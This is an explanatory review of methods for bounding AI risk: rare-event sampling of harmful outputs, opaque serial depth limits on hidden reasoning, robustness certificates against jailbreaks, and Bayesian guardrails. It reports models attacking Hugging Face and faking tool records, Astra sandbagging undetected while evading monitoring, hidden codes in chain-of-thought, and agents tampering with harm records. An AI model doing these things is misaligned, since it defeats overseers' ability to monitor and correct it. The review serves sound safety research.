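Suppose the original model gives harmful answers once in 10,000 samples and the unsafe version gives the same answers one time in five. Out of 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 100 are harmful. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, which is one in 10,000. If testers instead drew 500 samples from the original model, they would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

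Angell and colleagues report that their estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. But they excluded from the comparison any request for which the plain samples contained no harm. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for the accuracy of their smallest estimates, such as five in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

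In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) reran the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples to compare it with their own. Averaged over five runs, it estimated a failure rate of 2.1% for hate and harassment, compared with 3.8% from 10,000 plain samples, and 1.8% for disinformation, compared with 2.6%. Its estimate for illegal goods was too high, at 0.57% compared with 0.25%. The method made these errors on failures common enough to count directly, so its estimates for rarer ones may also be wrong.

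Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated much smaller probabilities in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* by training a copy of the model to favour the rare event, with a penalty for straying too far from the original. Most of their test events were simple, such as a certain token appearing somewhere in the output. A model computes a probability for every possible next token, including those it doesn't choose, so the researchers could accurately calculate an event's true probability without waiting for it to occur. For events on GPT-2 Small with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, 95% of estimates made with 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. Even including the training of the copy, the method used hundreds of times less compute than plain sampling.

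The researchers chose small models and harmless events so that they could check the results. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which adapts methods from statistical physics, describes the field as in its infancy. When Yang and colleagues tried that paper's sampler on their own test events, the sampler found none of the events rarer than about one in 100,000.

### Why the estimates tend to be too low

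Importance sampling is *unbiased* if the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can. This means that the average over many runs equals the true probability *μ*. It doesn't mean that a typical run is close to *μ*. Because the estimate can never be negative, a result called Markov's inequality limits how often it can be far too high:

$$P(\hat{\mu} \ge k\mu) \le \frac{1}{k}$$

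The estimate can reach *kμ* in at most 1/*k* of runs. If it did so more often, those runs alone would push the average above *μ*, and the other runs couldn't bring it back down because estimates are never negative. So the estimate exceeds 20 times the true rate at most one time in 20, and dividing it by 20 gives a 95% lower bound. For example, if the estimate is one in 10,000, we can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least one in 200,000.

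Testers can get a tighter lower bound by repeating the estimate. The chance that five independent runs all give at least twice the true value is at most 1/32, so half of the smallest result is a lower bound with about 97% confidence. These lower bounds hold even if the unsafe version can't produce some of the harmful answers, because missing them only lowers the average, but they do not hold if the grader flags harmless answers as harmful.

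No matching upper bound follows, because almost every run can give an estimate that is far too low if a few give enormously high ones. In *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) estimate how probable a statistical model makes a set of data, and they call the logarithm of this kind of estimate a "stochastic lower bound". Their intuitive explanation for the asymmetry is that finding some large parts of a total is enough to show that it is large, but showing that it is small requires showing that nothing else is there.

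Suppose a model gives harmful answers in two ways, either openly or within a story. Steering makes open answers far more common but stories rarer, since disguising an answer serves little purpose once the model no longer refuses. For simplicity, assume that all answers of the same kind have the same weight.

| Kind of harmful answer | Probability in the original | Probability in the unsafe version | Weight |
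|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.0002 |
| Hidden in a story | 9 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 900 |

The true failure rate is one in 1,000. A run of 1,000 samples from the unsafe version contains about 500 open answers and, 99.9% of the time, no stories. The estimate is then 500 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 10,000. About one run in 1,000 includes a story, whose weight of 900 raises the estimate to about 90%. The average estimate over all possible runs equals the true rate, but a tester who does one run will almost certainly get a figure ten times too low.

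The usual checks would not reveal the problem. In a typical run, all the harmful answers have the same weight, which looks ideal, and a standard 95% interval would extend only about 6% on either side of the wrong estimate. Yang and colleagues use the spread of the weights to guide their training, but warn that it "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". In this example, 1,000 plain samples from the original model would have been more informative, with a 63% chance of including at least one failure.

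Liu and colleagues measured a similar error by changing the definition of failure after sampling. They had set up Angell and colleagues' method to estimate how often a small model wrote very toxic stories, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. The estimate was 1.2 in 10,000, but the true rate was about 2.9 in 10,000, because the sampler had concentrated on the worst stories and drawn too few of the milder ones.

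The paper's own method, *weighted ensemble* sampling, avoids this particular problem because every token comes from the original model. It pauses a batch of partly written answers at intervals and sorts them into groups. It then copies answers in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. With the lower threshold, it gave an estimate of about 2.9 in 10,000.

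The method is unbiased however the answers are grouped, but being unbiased does not make it reliable. When Liu and colleagues grouped the answers at random, the average over all runs was 2.1 in 100,000, roughly in line with the reference value of 1.2 in 100,000, but 91% of the runs returned zero. Grouping by the model's internal activity, and later by the toxicity score, cut the share of runs that returned zero to between 3% and 9% in the best versions.

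### What an upper bound would require

An importance-sampling estimate would become an upper bound if testers could prove a limit on the weights. If *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) is at most *C* for every harmful answer, then adding up all the harmful answers gives

$$\mu \le C \times q(\text{harmful})$$

The unsafe version fails often, so testers can put a tight upper limit on *q*(harmful) by counting its failures. If it gives harmful answers at most 30% of the time and makes every one of them at least 1,000 times as likely as the original does, the original's failure rate is at most 0.03%. It is difficult to show that this increase holds for every harmful answer. Even GPT-2 Small has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs, too many to check, and steering a model towards harm in general doesn't guarantee that each harmful answer becomes more likely, as in the example above, where the stories became 900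 times less likely.

Blending in the original model limits the weights too loosely to be useful. If the original contributes 10% of each token's probability, the weight can grow by up to a factor of ten per token, reaching as much as 10¹⁰⁰ after 100 tokens. Testers could instead draw a fixed share of whole answers from the original model. Importance sampling then gives a valid upper bound even on failures that the unsafe version never produces, but for those failures the bound is no better than the rule of three, because only answers from the original count towards it. If half of 1,000 answers come from the original and none shows that kind of failure, the 95% upper limit on its rate is 0.6%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 had come from the original.

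Grosse and colleagues obtained upper bounds in their own field by estimating the reciprocal, 1/*μ*. If that estimate is also non-negative and unbiased, Markov's inequality makes it unlikely to be far too high, so *μ* is unlikely to be far above the value it implies. Running the calculation in both directions therefore gives a probable lower bound and a probable upper bound. The reverse calculation has to start from an exact random draw from the distribution that the forward calculation approximates. Researchers have such a draw when they simulate the data themselves, because they know the hidden values that produced it. Grosse and colleagues knew of no way to get accurate upper bounds on real data.

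For a language model, the exact draw would be a harmful answer chosen at random from those the original model gives. The average of *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) over such answers is *q*(harmful)/*μ*, which can't exceed 1/*μ*, so Markov's inequality would give an upper bound on *μ*. Exact draws would also reveal the missing stories in the example, since nine in ten would be a story that the unsafe version hardly ever produces. But to get even one, testers would have to sample the original model until it failed, which takes about 1/*μ* attempts on average, and they were trying to avoid running that many.

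To turn Jones and colleagues' extrapolated line into an upper bound, testers would need a limit on how far the tail can depart from the line beyond the observed queries, an allowance for random variation in the top ten scores, and a reason to think that real queries resemble the test queries. None of these papers proves an upper bound on harmful outputs at rates too low for plain sampling to detect.

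Testers can measure a method's errors on events with known probabilities, which serve as positive controls, and add a margin for those errors. Yang and colleagues' results would suggest multiplying an estimate by about 15. Applying that margin to harmful answers would give a judgemental bound, because testers would have to assume that the sampler misses no more of the harmful answers than it did of the test tokens.

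Another option is to use a method that usually overestimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares methods for estimating how often random inputs make a small model choose a given token, at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling over inputs often returned zero. An older method, which recombines parts of the model's internal activity as if they were independent, tended to overestimate, and it could score better when underestimates were penalized heavily. Parulekar and Liu recommend choosing a method based on how harmful each kind of error is, so auditors looking for catastrophic failures might prefer the older one. But its overestimates come from a false assumption of independence, and it might underestimate for another model or another kind of failure.

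## Upper bounds on hidden reasoning from model architecture

Researchers can calculate one kind of upper bound from a model's design, without running it. This bound is the longest chain of dependent steps the model can take before it has to write something down. If a dangerous plan needs a longer chain, some of the planning has to pass through the *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while reasoning, where a person or another model may be able to spot it.

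### Why a transformer has to write its reasoning down

Nearly all language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that turn the text so far into a prediction of the next token. Each layer works on the results of the layer below, and can also use what that layer computed for earlier tokens. Information never moves from a higher layer to a lower one. The model uses the top layer's result to pick a token, and that token is the only way for the result to return to the bottom layer. A model with 26 layers can therefore do at most 26 layers' worth of steps that each depend on the last before it has to write a token.

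The limit applies only to steps that depend on earlier steps. A hundred people can search a field much faster than one person, but they can't speed up a treasure hunt in which each clue gives the location of the next.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested three open models with and without written reasoning. Qwen-2.5-32B solved 40% of school maths problems when it had to answer almost immediately, and 94% when it could write out its steps. On MMLU, a test made up largely of factual questions, the two scores were 82% and 84%. We would expect this pattern if models needed the text mainly for long chains of steps.

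### Counting the steps

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) express this limit as a number called *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a readable intermediate step. They chose not to count layers because people disagree about what a layer is.

Instead, they describe the model as a circuit made of simple gates. A gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function made of smooth pieces to a single number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Many circuits compute the same function *f*, and the depth of *f* is the depth of the shallowest one:

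$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C \text{ computes } f}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{Length}(P)$$

Here *C* is a circuit and *P* is a path through it. The definition limits the circuit's size because otherwise a table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a shallow circuit. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between the points researchers mark as readable, usually the input and every written token.

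Because the definition takes a minimum, any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. For example, adding eight numbers one after another takes seven steps, so the depth is at most seven. Adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on takes only three steps, which lowers the bound to three. Finding the true minimum for a large network would require ruling out every shallower circuit, which is probably intractable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore count the depth of the circuit formed by the network's own operations.

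The worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add in pairs | Replace negatives | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

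The total of 9 is a correct but very loose upper bound. With its weights fixed, this network turns one number into another, and its graph consists of straight segments. The definition allows a single gate to compute any such function, so the true depth is 1. Real language models have far too many inputs for this shortcut, but nobody knows how far their true depths are below the published bounds.

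For Google's open Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds of 4,490 steps for the 1B version (one billion parameters) and 11,662 for the 27B version. The formula for the 1B model is 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens of text. At the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens, the logarithm is 15, so the text length contributes 120 steps. Doubling that length would add eight more.

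They also wrote a program that does in seconds what takes hours by hand. It misses some shortcuts, so its figures for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the hand calculations. They still work as upper bounds, but the error may distort comparisons between models. The program gave 4,096 for a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only part of its network for each token, and 11,268 for the ordinary Gemma 3 12B. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. But a lower upper bound doesn't prove a lower depth, and the order of the bounds can reverse. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, used the same program on Gemma 4 and got 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts version and 13,750 for the largest ordinary one.

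### How depth grows in other designs

In the formulas below, *L* is the number of layers, *D* is the number of values in each layer's internal state, and *T* is the number of tokens. *T*꜀ is the number of reasoning steps a model takes without writing readable tokens. The formulas omit constant factors, so they show how depth grows rather than its exact value.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Effect of ten times as much reasoning |
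|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | *L*(log *T* + log *D*) | Slight increase |
| Recurrent network, which passes an unreadable state from token to token | (*L* + *T*) log *D* | Up to about ten times as deep |
| Latent reasoning, which feeds the model's internal state back in place of text | *L* × *T*꜀ (log *T* + log *D*) | About ten times as deep |

If Gemma 3 1B reasoned for 1,000 steps in its internal state instead of in text, its bound would rise from about 4,500 to about 4.5 million. A model that can read and write a memory that people can't read, and keep that memory across conversations, has no bound in terms of *L*, *T* and *D*, since it can keep building on what it stored.

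### Whether the tokens are readable

The same jump to 4.5 million would occur if Gemma wrote 1,000 ordinary tokens that nobody could understand. The calculation assumes a list of readable points, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that drawing up this list takes judgement. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, and whether training rewarded resemblance to human writing more than anything else.

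DiffusionGemma, a model from Google DeepMind, shows how much depends on this judgement. It drafts a block of many tokens at once and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on the current draft and, for each position, a vector (a list of numbers) that blends the tokens it is considering. If these intermediate states are unreadable, the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times the figure for the Gemma 4 model from which Google adapted it. If they are readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times that figure. (DiffusionGemma normally stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the higher figure is about three times what is typical.)

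Engels and colleagues tested whether the vectors hold anything people could not read. When they kept only tokens the model gave more than a 3% chance, the model did as well as before on coding, maths and science tests. Even in the earliest revisions, over 85% of these tokens matched a word that ended up at or near that position, or were similar in meaning to one.

This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma doesn't *need* unreadable information for those tests, but the unmodified model may still use some. Even the reduced vectors contain the exact probabilities of the remaining tokens. The lower of the two bounds also holds only if someone keeps the drafts. In one experiment, Engels and colleagues asked for a number sequence in which the word "Gold" replaced any final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and only then changed it to "Gold", so the finished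 answer didn't show that step.

### Redwood Research's version

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, written at Redwood Research, replace much of the judgement about readability with rules about how developers build the model. Under their rules, a point in the computation counts as readable if it meets these conditions:

- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
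- It can output only tokens whose meanings came from that early training, apart from a few with a fixed meaning, such as an end-of-text marker.
- Developers have not changed the model to treat those tokens as some other kind of data.
- Training does not send corrections backwards through the tokens, as if they were adjustable internal values.

These rules exclude latent reasoning, invented tokens with no human meaning, and blends of several tokens. Sheffield and colleagues call the resulting measure *NLS depth*, where NLS stands for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated. A developer can work it out from the architecture, the training plan and the intended deployment before training starts, so it can inform the decision whether to train the model.

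NLS depth does not depend on the text a model actually produces, so it stays the same even if reinforcement learning turns the model's reasoning into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately, and they recommend measuring separately how well people can monitor the reasoning. A low NLS depth means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens that started out as ordinary language, but people may no longer be able to understand those tokens.

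They also use more powerful gates, each of which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and cap the circuit at 10²⁶ gates. For Gemma 3 1B, they count 73 steps in each of 22 layers that look at nearby text, 79 in each of four layers that look at all of it, and 32 for reading in the text and choosing a token:

$$22 \times 73 + 4 \times 79 + 32 = 1{,}954$$

This is less than half of DeepMind's 4,490, but the two figures don't conflict. DeepMind's circuit also satisfies Redwood's rules, so 4,490 is a valid but looser upper bound on NLS depth. Redwood's figure can't serve as a bound under DeepMind's rules, because one of Redwood's gates may compute what takes several of DeepMind's. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest that companies with secret architectures report their depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculating both the same way.

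By Sheffield and colleagues' count, no open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000. If past trends continue, the depth of standard transformers will double every three to four years. Comparing models by NLS depth can mislead. DeepSeek-V4-Pro looks unusually deep partly because it repeats a small calculation on just 16 numbers at a time. Sheffield and colleagues think this calculation could not hide any dangerous reasoning, and ignoring it makes the model's longest path 25% shorter.

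### OpenAI's comparison with GPT-4

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra partly as a *looped transformer*. As Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …*, such a model runs a block of layers several times before it writes a token. Each extra loop adds depth. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

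Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reproduces the post, which TNW (2026) dates to 2 September.

If this is correct, Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4. That rules out the most alarming possibility, a model that reasons for thousands of unreadable steps. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't turn the ratio into a number of steps. The quoted statement also leaves out how OpenAI counts depth and which points it treats as readable. And depth could still have increased fourfold from one recent model to the next, if the earlier one had half of GPT-4's depth and Astra has double. Sheffield and colleagues think a two- or threefold increase is possible.

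The statement also does not cover other settings of the same model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher now at METR, pointed out that the statement is consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI has set low but could easily turn up. At least one research model, Huginn, was trained with up to 32 loops and could use 64 afterwards. According to the article on Astra's architecture, hundreds of loops would probably be impractical in a leading model, but this is a key uncertainty.

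A factor of two in the number of layers may also matter more than it seems. The same article mentions experiments on open models in which models with 1.3 times as many layers had twice the 50% time horizon without written reasoning. If that held generally, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by about six. This is a rough estimate, because the researchers weren't confident in the 1.3 figure and repeating old layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

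### What a low ceiling leaves open

An upper bound *U* on a model's depth rules out a dangerous task only if *U* < *N*, where *N* is the smallest number of steps in which the task can be done. Researchers can calculate *U* by constructing a circuit that does what the model does. But they would also need a lower bound on *N*, which means proving that no circuit of depth *U* or less could do the task.

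Nobody has proved that a task like planning an escape from monitoring is beyond a model's hidden reasoning. Complexity theorists believe that some planning problems are beyond any shallow circuit of reasonable size, but their results describe what happens as problems grow without limit. Kurtulush examined one proven limit on transformers and found that, for a model with 28 layers, it applies only once the prompt reaches about 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens.

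*N* may also be smaller than people expect. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative and tried to fake records of their tool use. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that a model might only have to work out silently how to fake a tool's output, rather than plan a whole escape. Faking the output could then give it more time to think unobserved.

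Depth also does not limit parallel work. Researchers gave Astra competition maths problems without letting it write any reasoning, and it solved 77% of them. When they added a meaningless list of the numbers from 1 to 500 to each question, its score rose by 12 percentage points. The filler lets a transformer do more computation in parallel but adds hardly any sequential steps. A group of models could do much more parallel work if they exchanged unreadable data, so Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total computation between readable points.

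Memorised skills need few steps. For example, an experienced chess player may recognise a winning position that a beginner would have to analyse move by move. Some developers train models to compress several written steps into a single pass through the layers. This training doesn't change NLS depth, so a model can learn to do more within the same upper bound.

Finally, a model could hide its reasoning in readable text. Gemma 3 1B chooses each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so a token can carry up to 18 bits. A model that used some of those bits for a private code could reason at length in text that seemed to be about something else. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that transformers can support undetectable codes of this kind.

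OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports no evidence of such codes, and infers that the risk of evasion "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks". That inference depends on how well OpenAI's search detects codes. To support an upper bound, OpenAI would have to show that the search succeeds on positive controls, which are models known to use such codes. Evasion on simple tasks can still matter, because when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected.

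### Performance without a chain of thought

Testers can also find a lower bound on what a model can do silently by making it solve problems without writing out its reasoning. Each success counts towards that bound, provided that the model had not memorised the answer. According to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), Greenblatt wrote that Astra seems able to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head".

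Tests on the same tasks show a large improvement over GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model.

| Task, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
| ARC-AGI-2 pattern puzzles | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Astra also made no mistakes on a task that required following up to ten links in a row. Even this doesn't prove that it took ten steps in sequence, because it could have joined links in pairs, as in the addition example, and finished in four rounds.

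Astra's time horizon without written reasoning is much harder to determine, because it scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks. Fitting the usual curve to the short-answer tests gives 2.5 hours, with a 95% interval that starts at 13 minutes and has no meaningful upper end. The testers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes.

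The one-hour figure depends on failures that nobody observed, so it is not an upper bound on Astra's ability. When the testers varied the number and length of the imaginary tasks, the upper end ranged from 28 minutes to 219 hours. The lower end stayed between 6 and 11 minutes, so it is reasonable to treat Astra's horizon as at least several minutes on tasks like those in the tests.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that models become "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all" as the initial stage of training improves, and lists this among the reasons OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring chains of thought. If OpenAI's present models are still within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth, the limit on depth has left room for a large increase in silent ability. Researchers can't calculate how much room remains, because they measure the limit in computing steps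 and performance in test scores or minutes of human work, and have no reliable way to convert between them.

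## What proofs and internal evidence can bound

A model's accuracy under attack is easier to bound than its silent reasoning, because researchers can find both a lower and an upper bound on accuracy in the same unit.

### Attacks and certificates

A model's *robust accuracy* is the share of inputs on which it stays right whatever an attacker does within a stated limit, such as changing up to three words. One successful attack proves that an input is not robust. A *certificate*, a mathematical proof that no permitted change can alter the answer, proves that it is. Suppose researchers take 100 inputs, certify 60 and break 25. The other 15 could go either way, so the robust accuracy *R* on these inputs lies between 60% and 75%:

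$$\frac{60}{100} \le R \le 1-\frac{25}{100}$$

A stronger attack can only lower the upper bound, and a stronger proof method can only raise the lower bound. For new inputs of the same kind, sampling error widens the range to about 51–82%, with 95% confidence in each bound.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, studied both upper and lower bounds on the robustness of language models. They paired each of three open models with each of four defences that involve no randomness, then attacked the combinations using 50 harmful prompts from AdvBench. In eleven of the twelve combinations the model refused none of the prompts, and in the other it refused 2%. The results depended heavily on the quality of the attack. On one defended model, a version of the attack with a set-up flaw succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 88% for the corrected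 version and 99.3% with more computing time. A tester with only the flawed version would have put the upper bound on robustness at 92% instead of under 1%.

Defences that randomly alter the prompt seemed to do much better, with refusal rates of 62% to 88% under the same attack. Chen and colleagues think these figures are far too high. Their attacker could add 20 tokens, enough to change what a request appears to mean, and they suspect that the randomness makes attacks harder to find but doesn't remove the weakness.

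Randomness does make a certificate possible, though. Suppose a detector looks for harmful prompts, and a program hides each token from it with probability *β*. Let *g*(*x*) be the share of these random versions of prompt *x* that the detector flags. If an attacker changes *d* tokens to make a new prompt *x*′, there is a probability *β*ᵈ that the program hides every change, in which case the detector sees exactly what it would have seen before. Therefore

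$$g(x') \ge g(x) - (1-\beta^{d})$$

If each version of a prompt hides nine in ten tokens and the detector flags 95% of the versions, it will flag at least 54% after any five tokens are changed. A system that blocks prompts flagged more than half the time will therefore still block this one after any five changes. With six changes the bound falls to 48%, so the certificate covers only five. Hiding more tokens extends the certificate but gives the detector less text to classify.

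Chen and colleagues used a tighter version of this argument, with random substitutions instead of hidden tokens, to certify a detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens. A detector based on Llama-3-8B reached 6.41, but only for changes within a set region at the end of the prompt. The method needs only the detector's answers, so it also works with larger models. However, almost any rewording changes more than two tokens, and the certificate covers the detector, not the model that answers the user.

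Some certificates also depend on assumptions that real attacks violate. SmoothLLM is a defence that makes random changes to a prompt's characters and combines the resulting answers. Its original guarantee held only if every attack failed once some fixed number of characters had changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that attacks' success rates fall gradually as more characters change, and replaced the assumption with a curve based on two known kinds of attack. This is more realistic, but a new attack's success rate might fall more slowly than the curve implies.

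Other programs try to prove a property of a network from its weights. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual contest in which such programs earn ten points for a correct proof or counterexample and lose 150 for a wrong answer. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the benchmark devoted to transformers used two networks with at most 76,000 parameters each and allowed each pixel to change by only 1/255 of its range. Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, has about 13,000 times as many parameters. The designers of that benchmark had also removed every image that an attack could break or a basic method could easily certify, which left cases like the undecided 15 above.

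### Turning an explanation into a proof

These certificates cover small changes to one input at a time. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) aims to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all its possible inputs. Subtracting that bound from 100% gives an upper bound on the model's error rate, without the sampling that the rule of three requires.

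The most obvious way to prove how well a model performs is to run it on every input, but this is only feasible for toy models. Gross and colleagues wanted to skip most of the cases by using *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out what algorithm a network has learned. Their task, Max-of-K, was to output the largest of *K* numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million inputs, few enough to run them all and check the proofs against the results. They trained 151 one-layer transformers from different random seeds (starting points), which averaged 99.92% accuracy. The models all worked in much the same way. Their attention to a number grew about 3.4-fold for each increase of one in its size, and they then copied the number they were attending to.

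The team turned this explanation into 102 proof strategies. Each pairs a calculation on the model's weights with a theorem that the result never exceeds the model's true accuracy. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes the worst case. One strategy shows that if a model is right on certain simplified lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the full list.

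| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Try only the simplified lists | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| The same, with a cruder treatment of errors | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

The second proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes 16 times less arithmetic than the second, but its guarantee is another 25 points lower. Every row uses the same models, so a low guarantee can result from a crude proof rather than a bad model.

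Among proofs of the same length, those based on explanations closer to what the model does tended to give tighter bounds, so proofs can be used to grade explanations. Interpretability could use such a method. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two research groups that gave apparently valid but incompatible accounts of the same model, and they consider compact proofs a promising way to evaluate such accounts.

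Scaling the method up is hard because small errors compound. An explanation never matches a network exactly, and without knowing how the mismatches combine, the proof has to assume that they combine as badly as possible. If *K*ₗ is the most by which layer *l* can magnify an error and *η*ₗ is the new error added there, the bound on the total error *ε* grows like this:

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \eta_l$$

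If each of 30 layers could at worst double an error, the bound on an error in the first layer would grow about a billionfold, even though most of that error might cancel out in the real network. Gross and colleagues had this problem even in a one-layer model. When they approximated four matrices separately, their error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They speculate that there may often be no short explanation of why errors cancel.

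*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) addresses a different bottleneck, the need to write each proof by hand. A *crosscoder* is a second network that describes a model's activity at many layers with one shared list of features. The paper shows how to turn any crosscoder into a proof, in principle. In small story-writing models, the bounds were informative for a single layer of one kind but vacuous for the whole model, meaning no better than what was known without a proof. Much of the error came from features acting on the same neuron at once. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the leading feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but also increased reconstruction error by 20%. This should help future proofs, but it did not produce a useful bound for a whole model.

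Even a perfect proof of this kind needs a precise definition of failure, which is easy to formalise for a failure like naming the wrong number but not for one like helping someone build a weapon.

### A bound on harm across hypotheses

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose bounding the probability that an AI agent's next action causes harm, so that a guardrail can block the action if the bound is too high. They compare the method to a committee whose members each have a different theory of the world. One theory is right, but nobody knows which. The highest chance of harm that any member predicts is then an upper bound on the true chance.

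Consulting every theory, however far-fetched, would block nearly everything, so the method keeps only the more probable ones. It gives each theory a *prior* probability and updates it on the evidence to get a *posterior* probability. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction *α* of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Here is an invented example with *α* = 0.05.

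| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% | Yes |
| B | 30% | 1% | Yes |
| C | 8% | 20% | Yes |
| D | 2% | 90% | No |

The upper bound is 20%, from theory C. The probability-weighted average would be only 3.8%. With *α* = 0.01, theory D would also be included, and the bound would rise to 90%.

If *π* is the prior probability of the true theory, the bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − *δ*, as long as

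$$\alpha < \delta\pi$$

Misleading evidence can lower the true theory's posterior, but the probability that the posterior ever falls below *δπ* is at most *δ*. While the posterior stays above *δπ*, it is also above *α*, and the theory passes the cutoff because the combined posterior of any set of theories is at most 1.

The condition is demanding because 90% confidence with *α* = 0.05 requires a prior of more than one half on the true theory. With 1,000 theories that start out equally likely, *α* has to be below 0.0001, which is so low that a very improbable theory can rule out an action.

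Bengio and colleagues saw both problems in a small simulation. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown payouts, and a payout above a certain level caused an explosion that killed the agent and ended the game. At a low *α*, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little, while at a high *α* it died often. Even at a high *α*, the guardrail overestimated the risk in most cases, but these were mainly safer actions. It usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true 50% chance of causing an explosion. Limiting the risk of each action can also leave a high risk over a whole game. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of death, has a 93% chance of dying.

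The most doubtful premise is that the true theory is on the list. A complete theory of the world would be far too large to compute with, so Bengio and colleagues hope that future bounds can work with partial theories. They also expect to estimate the probabilities with a neural network, and an agent might learn to exploit the network's mistakes. The theories "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" fit the data equally well until somebody tampers with the records. A low enough *α* keeps both on the list, so the guardrail could still reject the first act of tampering, if tampering is a harm under the true theory.

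A later paper by some of the same researchers deals with the network that would estimate these probabilities. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call such a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind a guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. They prove that

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

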